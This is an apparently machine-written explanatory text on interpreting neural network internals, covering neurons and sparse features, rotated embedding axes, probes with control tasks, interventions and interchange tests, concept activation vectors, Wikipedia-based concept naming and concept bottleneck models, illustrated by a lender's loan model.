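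One of their tests is subject-verb agreement. The model should favor "are" over "is" after "The parents", and "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers choose a set of neurons, fix all the others at their average values, and check whether the model still favors the right verb. Then they fix only the chosen neurons and check that the preference disappears. A set of about 200 neurons passed both checks almost perfectly, and the same task requires about as many sparse autoencoder features.

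Neurons did worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had used the output of the MLP layer instead of its neurons. An MLP layer computes its neurons' values by applying a function to each separately, then mixes these values to produce the vector it adds to the residual stream. The coordinates of that vector have no special status. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, the sets they needed were about 100 times smaller, as one would expect from the theory of privileged bases. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap.

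Some of the neurons also had roles that people could understand. The researchers gave the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and looked for neurons that helped produce the capital. An automatic system had already described one of them as responding to the word "is" when the text is about state capitals. Changing the strength of this one neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas".

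Even when a method finds a small set of neurons behind an answer, each neuron may have several unrelated uses in other texts, which a test on a single question wouldn't reveal. For the Dallas question, the method returned 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out by hand 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. The others also influenced the answer. Arora and colleagues say that there are still too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Still, their result means that anyone who proposes a new set of directions for a language model should first show that it does better than the neurons.

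### Training a network to be readable

Another option is to change the training so that concepts have to line up with neurons. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) does this by removing most of the connections. After each training step, the program sets all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many coordinates. The sparsity also gives the residual stream a preferred set of coordinates, because rotating them would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

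The models learned to predict Python code. One test was whether a model closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers could explain how one model does this in terms of 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When closing the quotation, the model uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to choose the closing one.

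Across 20 tasks of this kind, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Only some neurons and other components had a single meaning across all the training data. For harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several components that also did other jobs, though much less than in ordinary models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial share of the surviving weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models.

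Setting more of a model's weights to zero makes it easier to read but, if the total number of weights stays the same, worse at predicting text. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but computers handle scattered zeros inefficiently. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. A lender with a narrow task might accept a weaker model that is readable, but most of the models people want explained are ordinary ones that already exist.

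### Choosing better axes afterwards

If a model's vectors can be rotated freely, researchers can look for a rotation whose axes people can read. To compare rotations, they need a test of readability, which for word embeddings is usually the word-intrusion test. People see the five words with the highest values on a dimension, plus a sixth that scores low on that dimension but high on another, and try to pick out the sixth. Given "daughter, wife, sister, mother, son, bigram", anyone can pick out "bigram", which suggests that the dimension has something to do with family. If people can't find the intruder, the top words probably have nothing obvious in common.

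Asking people about 300 dimensions of many models is slow, so Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, used a calculation instead. They divided the average distance between the intruder and the top words by the average distance among the top words. If the top words are on average 0.5 apart and the intruder is on average 0.8 from them, the score is 1.6. A score of 1 means the intruder is, on average, as close to the top words as they are to each other.

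Park and colleagues borrowed their rotations from psychology, where researchers use them to interpret questionnaires. The method looks for a rotation that leaves each item with a few large values and many small ones. In one questionnaire, the statement "Engineering fascinates me" had values of 0.67 and 0.63 on two unnamed factors, so it was tied about equally to both. After rotation the values were 0.16 and 0.91, and the second factor was clearly interest in engineering. On word vectors from the English Wikipedia, the method raised the word-intrusion score from 1.26 to 1.60 for one widely used kind of embedding and from 1.10 to 1.29 for another.

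The top words on one of the original dimensions were "mining, footballer, population, laps, settled". After rotation, one dimension had "twitter, facebook, youtube, myspace, internet" and another had "paintings, portraits, painting, drawings, painter". The rotation preserved every dot product, so the vectors did just as well as before on tests of word similarity.

This is consistent with Zobnin's proof that rotation can't raise total interpretability, because Zobnin's measure counts every word in the vocabulary on every dimension, whereas the word-intrusion test uses only the top five. A rotation can make the top words of many dimensions more coherent without changing the total over all words. People naming a dimension will mostly look at its top words, so the gain is real, but a name chosen from five words may fit the other 300,000 badly. The calculated score also takes its distances from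 the embedding itself, so it can show that the top words are close together there, but not that a person would have a name for what they share.

*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) uses independent component analysis, which looks for axes whose values are as independent of one another as possible. Mixtures of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, so an axis whose values form a bell curve is probably a mixture. The method therefore rescales the data, then searches for the rotation that makes the values along each axis look least like a bell curve. An axis for cars, for example, should be near zero for most words and very high for a few.

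Yamagiwa and colleagues named each axis after the word with the highest value on it. The word "ferrari" had high values on the axes "cars" and "italian", and "kurosawa" on "film" and "japanese", so a few axes were enough to give a word's approximate meaning. The method scored 1.57 on the word-intrusion test, compared with 1.26 for one of the rotations from psychology on the same vectors. Similar axes appeared when they analyzed embeddings for seven languages separately, which would be surprising if the axes were only an accident of one model. But the match between languages was far from perfect. When they used the axes to translate single words from English into five other European languages, the first guess was right 19% of the time with one set of embeddings and 43% with another. Methods that had learned from a bilingual word list were right about 80% of the time or more.

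Neurons were easier to interpret than random directions in Network Dissection, but other directions can be easier still. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) learned new axes for several image networks and found them easier to interpret than the original neurons.

Researchers can also decide in advance what the axes should mean. In *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018) assigned each dimension a group of related words from Roget's Thesaurus. They then added a training penalty that pushed the words in each group towards high values on its dimension. Related words that were not in the thesaurus moved the same way, and the vectors did no worse on the standard tests. Because the penalty acts on single coordinates, the vectors can no longer rotate freely. Other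 researchers have built axes between opposites, such as "cold" and "hot", so that low values have a meaning as well as high ones. This works better for properties with opposite extremes, such as temperature, than for concepts with no opposite, such as Texas.

None of these methods can produce more axes than the vectors have dimensions, a limit Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge for their own method. A space of 300 dimensions has at most 300 independent axes, and a vocabulary of 300,000 words surely involves more than 300 concepts. In the example of the three colours, we could rotate the plane until green lay exactly along an axis, but red and blue would then each have values on both axes. Giving every colour its own entry requires a list of three directions in a two-dimensional space.

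## What makes a translation correct

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in the lender's language model that is high for applicants whose pay arrives irregularly, and labels it "irregular income". Whether this label is good enough depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to sort applications only needs it to match the right ones. Someone who has to tell an applicant why the lender refused her needs it to be true of how the model computed her score. A translation can be tested in at least five ways:

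- Prediction: a person who knows only the label can tell which inputs make the unit active.
- Decoding: a separate program can work out the concept from the activation.
- Reconstruction: a separate program can rebuild the activation from the words.
- Intervention: changing the activation changes the model's output as the translation predicts.
- Understanding: the intended readers know what the words mean.

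The tests are independent enough that a translation can pass any one of them and fail another:

| Passes | Case | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The direction is high for exactly the right applicants, but later layers ignore it | Intervention |
| Decoding | A powerful program calculates irregularity from pay dates stored in the activation, which the model never does | Intervention |
| Reconstruction | A program rebuilds the activation from a string of nonsense syllables | Understanding |
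| Intervention | Lowering the direction raises these applicants' scores, but the direction is also high for Portuguese recipes | Prediction |
| Understanding | An employee writes a clear sentence without looking at the network | Intervention |

Understanding depends on the reader. A phonetician knows what "roundedness preceded by frontalness" means, but most people who type verbs into a language model do not. There is also no agreed way to combine the tests. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still had to propose a common framework for evaluating claims about what networks do internally in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

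### Finding a book and knowing what is in it

A library could number its 100,000 books in the order it bought them. A librarian could then use the number 48,213 to find exactly one book, but the number would give no information about the book's contents.

Now suppose the reader's note says "48,213, a history of whaling". The librarian can find the book by its number alone, so they would bring the same book even if it were about cookery. Getting the right book therefore doesn't confirm the description, and somebody has to open the book to check it.

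Reconstruction from text has the same weakness. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description that lists words that trigger the activation, such as "unfortunately", and also states its purpose, which is to break bad news gently. A program may need only the list of words to rebuild the activation. If so, replacing the stated purpose with a false one, such as estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only if the new wording happened to change the rebuilt vector.

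### Labels that fit only one collection of texts

Researchers often label a unit by looking for what the inputs that activate it most have in common. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish between detecting a concept and separating it. A unit detects a concept if it is active for every instance of it. It separates the concept only if it is also inactive for everything else. A unit that is active for all tigers and all cars detects tigers but doesn't separate them. A researcher whose pictures include no cars would see nothing wrong with labeling it "tiger".

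In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied the last layer of BERT, a Google language model that gives each sentence a vector of 768 numbers. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences with the highest values on neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the highest-scoring sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each collection alone would have suggested a clear label that failed on the other two.

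To find out how common this was, the researchers took 25 neurons, 33 random directions and 29 random sets of sentences from four collections. Two people read ten sentences at a time and noted any pattern, without knowing whether the sentences were a random set or the ones that most activated a neuron or direction. Both people found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of the random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

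Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, each collection occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences with the highest activations come from a different region for each collection. Second, the top sentences along almost any direction tend to be alike, as do the top images in an image network. Third, some annotators see patterns more readily than others. One reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

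Some directions did keep their meaning. The researchers checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. In any single collection, this was true of more than a fifth of word-neuron pairs. It was true in all four collections for less than 2% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce. The researchers recommend testing every label on several collections. This makes a label's predictions more trustworthy, but it can't show whether the model uses what the label describes.

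### What a probe can learn by itself

Researchers usually decode a model's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from them. A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't represent the concept, because it may infer the concept from other information in the activations. For example, if an activation identifies the word "dog", the probe can learn that "dog" is a noun.

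Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can learn by memorizing words' tags. They trained probes on about 40,000 sentences to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in the vocabulary, so "dog" might get tag 17 wherever it appears, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. Since the random tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

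| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe did almost as well on the meaningless task as on the real one, so its score of 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, the large probe scored 92.3% on the real version and 93.0% on the random one.

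The control also complicates comparisons between layers, because the layer with the higher accuracy may not represent parts of speech better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between its accuracy on real and random tags was larger on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Word identity is probably easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, so a probe there can rely more on memorized words.

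Hewitt and Liang recommend reporting this gap, which they call selectivity, alongside accuracy. They also recommend simple probes. Shrinking the hidden layer, training on fewer sentences or penalizing large weights could all increase selectivity, but dropout, the most popular way of constraining probes, did not reliably increase it.

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept can be decoded and whether later computation uses it, and notes that probing alone cannot establish that it is used.

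### Changing the activation

Šekrst and Geld call an explanation faithful when the role it gives an internal state is the role that state actually plays in producing the output. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. For example, the claim that the model has decided to break bad news gently is very plausible but may be false.

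Changing a feature and observing the model's answer directly tests the feature's role. Šekrst and Geld use as their benchmark an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The label implied that the swap would produce this particular wrong answer, and the model could have answered differently. This kind of evidence is hard to get because working out the path from question to answer took a great deal of human effort for each prompt.

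A feature can predict an answer perfectly and still contribute little to it. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) gave GPT-2 small, an old language model, sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the restaurant, John gave a pen to", which should continue with "Mary". Munigety used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were active when a particular name was the right answer. Ten of them, used as detectors, perfectly distinguished sentences with that answer from sentences without the name. When Munigety removed fifteen such features at once, the model still ranked the right name above the wrong one in 98% of the sentences.

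Removing a feature reduced the model's preference for that feature's name by about 0.7, from an average of 3.8, and hardly affected other names. Munigety concludes that the model has other routes to the same answer. So it is partly faithful to say that a feature stands for Mary as the recipient, but mostly wrong to say that the model answered "Mary" because of that feature. Among the ten features, the ones most specific to a name tended to have the smallest effects, though ten is too few to support a general rule. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the features stayed strongly active, but removing them had only about half the effect. Researchers therefore have to check prediction and intervention separately on new texts too.

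### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, combines decoding and intervention in an account of what it takes for a network to represent a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. It has three conditions, which Harding takes from the philosophy of cognitive science:

1. Information: the network's activations carry information about the property.
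2. Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

A probe tests for information in the activations. If half of all subjects are singular, a person who hasn't seen a sentence lacks 1 bit of information about whether its subject is singular. Suppose a probe predicts this with an average loss of 0.2 bits on new sentences, where the loss is a standard penalty for wrong or unsure predictions. The activations then carry at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits of this information, and a better probe might find more.

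To test whether a network uses information about a property, a researcher changes an activation so that probes become less certain about the property, and checks whether the network's output gets worse. Nothing else in the activation should change. Harding's example is "The man with the children [blank] at us", where BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". If the preference disappears after a researcher removes the information about singular and plural, the reason may be that the change also damaged the information about which noun belongs to the verb. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions as before.

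No experiment can meet this requirement completely. Nobody can train a probe for every property, and when a network has more concepts than dimensions, their directions overlap, so removing one concept disturbs others. Harding suggests controlling for whatever appears in a plausible rival explanation and comparing the effect with that of random changes of the same size. An experiment can also remove too little. One common method removes everything that linear probes can find, but a more complex probe, and perhaps the network itself, can still recover the property.

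The third condition is meant to explain the network's failures. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher tests this by changing the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving the rest unchanged. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the activation had misrepresented the word. Otherwise, the mistake has another cause.

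Philosophers disagree about whether this condition belongs on the list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out because it argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also objects that tying representation to a particular task, as Harding does, makes the resulting claims less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) includes conditions that correspond to information and use but treats misrepresentation as redundant for its purposes. Harding doesn't offer the three conditions as a strict definition. The third is worth keeping when explaining a refused loan, because the applicant may want to know whether the model misrepresented a fact about her.

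### Several explanations that all pass

Interventions can rule out many explanations and still leave more than one. In the small network that answers yes when exactly one of two switches is on, the hidden unit may stand for "both on", with the network answering yes if at least one switch is on and "both on" is false. Researchers can test this explanation by running the network on (1, 0) but giving the hidden unit the value 1, which it normally has for (1, 1). The output unit's sum is then 1 − 2 = −1, so the network answers no. The explanation also predicts no, because "both on" is now true. If they run the network on (1, 1) with the hidden unit set to 0, the sum is 2, so the network answers yes, as the explanation predicts.

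Such a swap is called an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the explanation give the same output. This explanation's accuracy is 100%.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can get a perfect score. They trained a network on the same task, with two hidden layers of three units, small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 different parts of the network that each performed the whole task perfectly alone. On average, the units in each part could be read as logic gates in 536 different ways that were consistent with their values. The researchers also started with two candidate procedures and looked for units that matched their steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both procedures.

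To determine whether exactly one of two inputs is true, a network could check for "at least one" and "not both", or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". Both procedures always give the same answers, but their steps differ, so they are incompatible explanations of how the network reached its answer.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that worked equally well. The researchers couldn't search that whole network, and nobody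 has shown that large language models have this problem to the same degree.

Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve the problem, because many were equally simple. Méloux and colleagues suggest either requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out, or testing each explanation in several ways. Another option is to accept that there are several explanations and to state what a given one is for. Two explanations that predict the same effect of every relevant change are equally useful to a loan applicant who wants to know what to change, but not to an investigator who needs to know whether the model considered the applicant's nationality in reaching its answer.

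A perfect score means even less if the researcher allows any mapping, however complicated, between activations and the steps of an explanation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that more complex mappings score higher, and that non-linear ones reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on networks with random weights. For the task with Mary and John, near-perfect mappings existed even for untrained language models. These models had learned no procedure for choosing the name, so the mapping must have supplied it, much as Hewitt and Liang's large probe supplied the random tags.

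A flexible mapping may fit a network that doesn't do the computation the mapping describes. Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, but those miss any information that a network stores in another way. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the simplest probes found less of the grammatical structure than probes with a hidden layer, even when the researchers tuned those to be selective. A sensible precaution is to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network. If the mapping fits the copy just as well, its score isn't evidence of anything the network learned.

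## Concepts chosen by people and matched to the vectors

A lender that wants to know whether its language model represents irregular income can start with that concept and look for a matching vector. A researcher collects bank statements that people agree show irregular income, then searches the model's activations for a vector that distinguishes them from other statements. Readers will understand the label because it comes from their own vocabulary. But the researcher still has to check that the vector matches the label, and the model may use concepts that nobody thought to look for.

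### Finding a direction for a word

The simplest way to match a concept to the vectors is a linear probe, which measures an activation along one direction and classifies the concept as present if the result exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the direction so that the probe classifies as many examples correctly as possible.

Since a probe alone can't show that the network uses the concept, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, added a step that connects the direction to the network's output. To find out whether stripes matter when an image network recognizes zebras, a researcher does the following:

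1. Collect pictures of striped things, and random pictures for comparison.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the *concept activation vector*.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, compute the gradient of the network's zebra score. This is a vector that gives, for each dimension of the activation, how fast the score would rise if that number increased slightly.
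5. Take the dot product of the gradient and the concept activation vector. If it is positive, a small step in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra score.
6. Count the share of zebra photographs for which it is positive.

Suppose the layer has two dimensions, the "striped" direction is (0.6, 0.8), and there are four photographs:

| Photograph | Gradient | Change along "striped" |
|---|---|---|
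| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.00 |
| 2 | (−1, 0.2) | −0.6 + 0.16 = −0.44 |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.1) | 0.3 − 0.08 = 0.22 |
| 4 | (−0.4, 0.9) | −0.24 + 0.72 = 0.48 |

Three of the four results are positive, so the concept's score is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if the three positive results were a thousand times smaller. A high score therefore shows that stripes shift the answer in the same direction in most photographs, but not by how much. Kim and colleagues mention that the score could also take the size of the results into account.

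A classifier will find some boundary between almost any two sets of pictures, so even a meaningless set produces a direction. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random pictures. A concept that raises the answer as often as it lowers it scores 0.5, so they keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This test removed a misleading result in which "dotted" had seemed important for zebras.

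### What the examples bring with them

Kim and colleagues applied the method to two widely used image classifiers. Some results were unsurprising, such as the importance of "red" for fire engines. Others revealed biases, such as the concept "female" being highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognize gender. Thirty pictures per concept were enough to show that "arms" mattered for dumbbells, probably because photographs of dumbbells often include the arm lifting them.

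Kim and colleagues also tested the method in a case where they could check separately what the networks relied on. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. The captions were always correct for one network and wrong at different rates for the other three. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on the captions would do badly. All four relied mainly on the picture to recognize cabs, but some relied more on the caption to recognize cucumbers. The concept scores closely matched these results.

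Heat maps did much worse. Fifty people looked at maps for two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption had mattered more. They were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

The weak point of concept activation vectors is the examples, because the direction captures whatever the examples have in common. Kim and colleagues made a direction from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, so the direction had probably picked up business suits. Sorting new pictures this way is an easy check on any label. Choosing better comparison pictures also helps. For stripes, dotted and meshed textures work better than random photographs because they differ from striped textures mainly in not being striped.

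A gradient also describes the effect of only a very small change. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that people usually want to know what would happen if a feature were absent, which is a much larger change, and that ordinary training gives a network no reason to react to both changes in the same way. Their objection is to gradients for single inputs, but it applies equally to concepts. We can't tell from a score of 0.75 whether the network would still answer "zebra" if the stripes were gone.

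The method identified a likely cause of errors in a network that graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The network often rated mild cases as moderate, and its answers for mild cases were sensitive to a kind of damage that doctors associate with moderate disease. The doctor who saw this result wanted the network to give that damage less weight in mild cases, but a concept activation vector only helps locate the problem and gave her no way to adjust the network.

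### Why the player can't just walk left

Concept classifiers can also explain a series of decisions. In *Bridging the Gap* (2020), Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues used them to answer questions about two games. In one, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a character collects treasure while avoiding traps. A program that plays it typically receives either the screen image or the contents of the console's memory. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that neither is easy for an ordinary user to understand.

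Suppose the program plans to climb down, jump over a skull and fetch a key, and the user asks why it doesn't simply walk left instead of jumping. The program can try the user's plan in its own model of the game and find that it fails at the skull. To explain why in the user's words, it needs a classifier for each concept the user considers relevant, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", and it also uses the negation of each. In these experiments the classifiers read the console's memory or the screen, but they could also read a network's activations. The program then searches for the condition that was missing:

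1. It lists every concept that was absent when the move failed.
2. It tries the same move in many nearby situations, which it reaches by making random moves.
3. Whenever the move works without a concept on the list, it crosses that concept off, because the move evidently doesn't require it.
4. It gives one of the remaining concepts as the explanation.

For example, the list might contain "holding the key", "on a ladder" and "no skull on the left". Walking left works on an empty platform without the key or a ladder, so the program removes the first two from the list. The move never works when there is a skull on the left. The program can then report to the user that the move failed because "no skull on the left" was false.

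If the program crosses off every concept, the word list is too small. For instance, if the user had never mentioned skulls, the move would eventually have worked without each of the other concepts, and the program would have crossed them all off. The program then reports that the list is too small instead of giving an explanation. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that it could then highlight the relevant part of the screen to help the user think of the missing word.

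The check can wrongly keep a concept that the move doesn't require if that concept happens to be present whenever the move works. Staying on the list is especially weak evidence for a concept that is present almost everywhere. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore give each candidate a probability that accounts for how common it is and how often its classifier is wrong. In one case from Montezuma's Revenge, the right concept was so common that its probability reached only 0.51, even after the program had eliminated all the others.

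The other game was Sokoban, in which the player pushes a box to a target. In one version, pushing the box from a pink cell carried a penalty of 10 points instead of 1. If a user's plan works but has a higher total penalty than the program's, the program searches for a few concepts that account for the difference and explains that pushing from a pink cell carries a penalty of at least 10. The concepts for this version came from seven graduate students, who played the game and described what seemed relevant. They came up with 38 different concepts.

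Sreedharan and colleagues then asked other graduate students which explanations they found more useful. Nineteen of 20 preferred being told which condition was missing over being told only which move had failed. In the version with extra costs, 16 of 20 preferred an explanation that named the concept behind a cost over a plain list of the costs.

They also tested whether the explanations helped people play. In this version of Sokoban, players had to turn on a switch before they could push the box, but nobody told them this. After each forbidden move, one group learned which condition was missing, and the other saw a heat map of what a game-playing program would focus on.

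| Explanation | Players | Average time | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition in words | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Heat map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

The heat map always included the switch, so these players looked in the right place but didn't know what to do there. The comparison favours words partly because the sentence states the rule and the map doesn't, but being able to state a rule is also the main argument for using words.

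These explanations describe what is wrong with the user's plan according to the program's model of the game, not how the program found its own plan. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the program chooses well given its model, but the program would give the same explanation if it had found the jump by luck. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) adds that the method works only if everyday concepts can describe the conditions and costs of moves, which may not be possible in more complex environments.

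### A ready-made vocabulary for text

Collecting examples for every concept takes a lot of work. For text embeddings there is a shortcut, because the model that embeds the texts can also embed the names of the concepts. Simhi and Markovitch (2022), in *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, take the names of Wikipedia's categories and run each one through the model. To translate the embedding v of some text, they measure its similarity to the embedding cᵢ of each name:

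translation of v = (sim(v, c₁), sim(v, c₂), …, sim(v, cₙ))

The similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which equals their dot product if both have length 1. If a text has the vector (0.8, 0.6), "team sports" has (1, 0) and "Spanish politics" has (0, 1), the translation begins with 0.8 for "team sports" and 0.6 for "Spanish politics". A reader can then look at the highest entries.

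Concepts can far outnumber dimensions. Wikipedia's categories form a hierarchy with 37 at the top level, 706 at the next and 3,467 at the third, while the embeddings in most of the experiments have 768 dimensions. A space can't have more independent axes than dimensions, but these concepts overlap, so they aren't all independent. A text that is close to "football" will also be close to "team sports". Simhi and Markovitch can also expand only the categories that matter for a given collection, so a set of medical articles gets many medical concepts and few about sport.

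To check that the translation keeps the information in the embedding, they trained one classifier on the original vectors and another on the translations, and counted how often the two agreed about a text's topic. With one type of classifier, agreement ranged from 61% to 96% across seven collections. But they point out that agreement doesn't show whether the names are right. If someone named each dimension with a random English word, the two classifiers would agree perfectly because the numbers wouldn't have changed.

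They therefore showed three graduate students the top three concepts for a text, but not the text itself, and asked which of two topics it belonged to. A classifier trained on the original embeddings had misclassified about half the texts, so a student who always named the true topic would have agreed with it only about half the time. The students agreed with classifiers of this kind in 65% to 85% of cases, depending on the collection and the classifier. The concepts therefore seem to convey something about how the model represents a text, including its mistakes. But each collection supplied at most 20 texts, so the percentages are imprecise.

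The translations also show how models differ. For "FC Barcelona", one model's top concepts were "government of Spain", "Spanish people" and "Catalan culture", while a second model's were all about sport. The original embeddings confirmed the difference, because the first model placed the club closer to "politics in Spain" than to an American football team, and the second did the opposite. For "Manhattan Project", the first model's top three concepts included "New York City nightlife".

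The method can't show whether a later step uses the similarity. It also depends on which concepts are in the vocabulary. Simhi and Markovitch tested it only on sorting texts by topic because their Wikipedia categories lacked the concepts for tasks such as judging whether a review is positive.

### Naming neurons from an encyclopedia

Wikipedia's categories can also provide names for single neurons. In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (2026), Dalal, Rayan and colleagues trained an image network to distinguish ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, kitchens and streets. They then tried to name the 64 neurons in the network's last hidden layer, using a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia.

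For each neuron, Dalal and colleagues found the highest value it had for any image. They used images that reached at least 80% of this value as positive examples and images that reached at most 20% as negative examples. People had already listed the objects in every image, and the researchers linked these objects to the hierarchy. A program then used logical rules to search for a class, or a combination of classes, that covered the positive examples and excluded the negative ones. For neuron 1, it found "crosswalk". Anyone can follow the program's steps from the objects to the name, which isn't possible when a language model picks the name.

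By the program's own measure, most of the names correctly classified at least 98% of the original positive and negative images. Dalal and colleagues then searched Google Images for each name and checked whether the new pictures activated the neuron. They accepted a name if at least 80% of the pictures did, and only 20 of the 50 neurons that were ever active had names that passed. The name "paper towels, jar" had correctly classified about 99.9% of the original images, but none of the 87 new pictures activated its neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same problem in BERT.

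Another set of new pictures confirmed that 19 of the 20 accepted neurons had reliably higher values for pictures of the named object than for other pictures. But many were active for other pictures too:

| Neurons | Name | Active for pictures of it | Active for other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crosswalk | 89% | 28% |
| 48 | road | 100% | 77% |
| 54 | skyscraper | 99% | 70% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 together | skyscraper | 81% | 13% |

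Activity in neuron 54 is therefore weak evidence that a picture contains a skyscraper. A skyscraper is much more likely if all four neurons are active together, as we would expect if the network stores the concept as a pattern across several neurons. Requiring a stronger activation also reduces false alarms. Only 7% of pictures without a skyscraper activate neuron 54 above 40% of its maximum value.

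Dalal and colleagues compared their method with two others. CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on both images and text to choose from 20,000 common English words, named only 8 neurons acceptably. GPT-4, which received lists of the objects in the images, named 27 acceptably, but many of its names were as broad as "kitchen" or "street scene", and several neurons shared the same one. Names from the encyclopedia were more specific, though people found GPT-4's easier to understand. A large vocabulary helps describe a neuron precisely, but it may include words like "tanklid" that mean little to most readers.

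### Models that have to use the named concepts

All these methods look for concepts in a network that may not use them. A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem by making its prediction from the concepts. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020, as Madsen and colleagues explain. One part of the network turns the input into a score for each concept on a list, and another computes the answer from those scores alone. Training penalizes errors in the concept scores as well as in the answer, so each training example needs labels for both.

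In the original design, the last step is a weighted sum. Suppose our lender builds such a model with two concepts, each scored from 0 to 1:

loan score = 0.80 − 0.4 × (high debts) − 0.3 × (irregular income)

The applicant gets 0.6 for high debts and 0.5 for irregular income, so her loan score is 0.80 − 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.41. The lender requires 0.50 and refuses the loan. The formula shows that high debts lowered her score by 0.24 and irregular income lowered it by 0.15.

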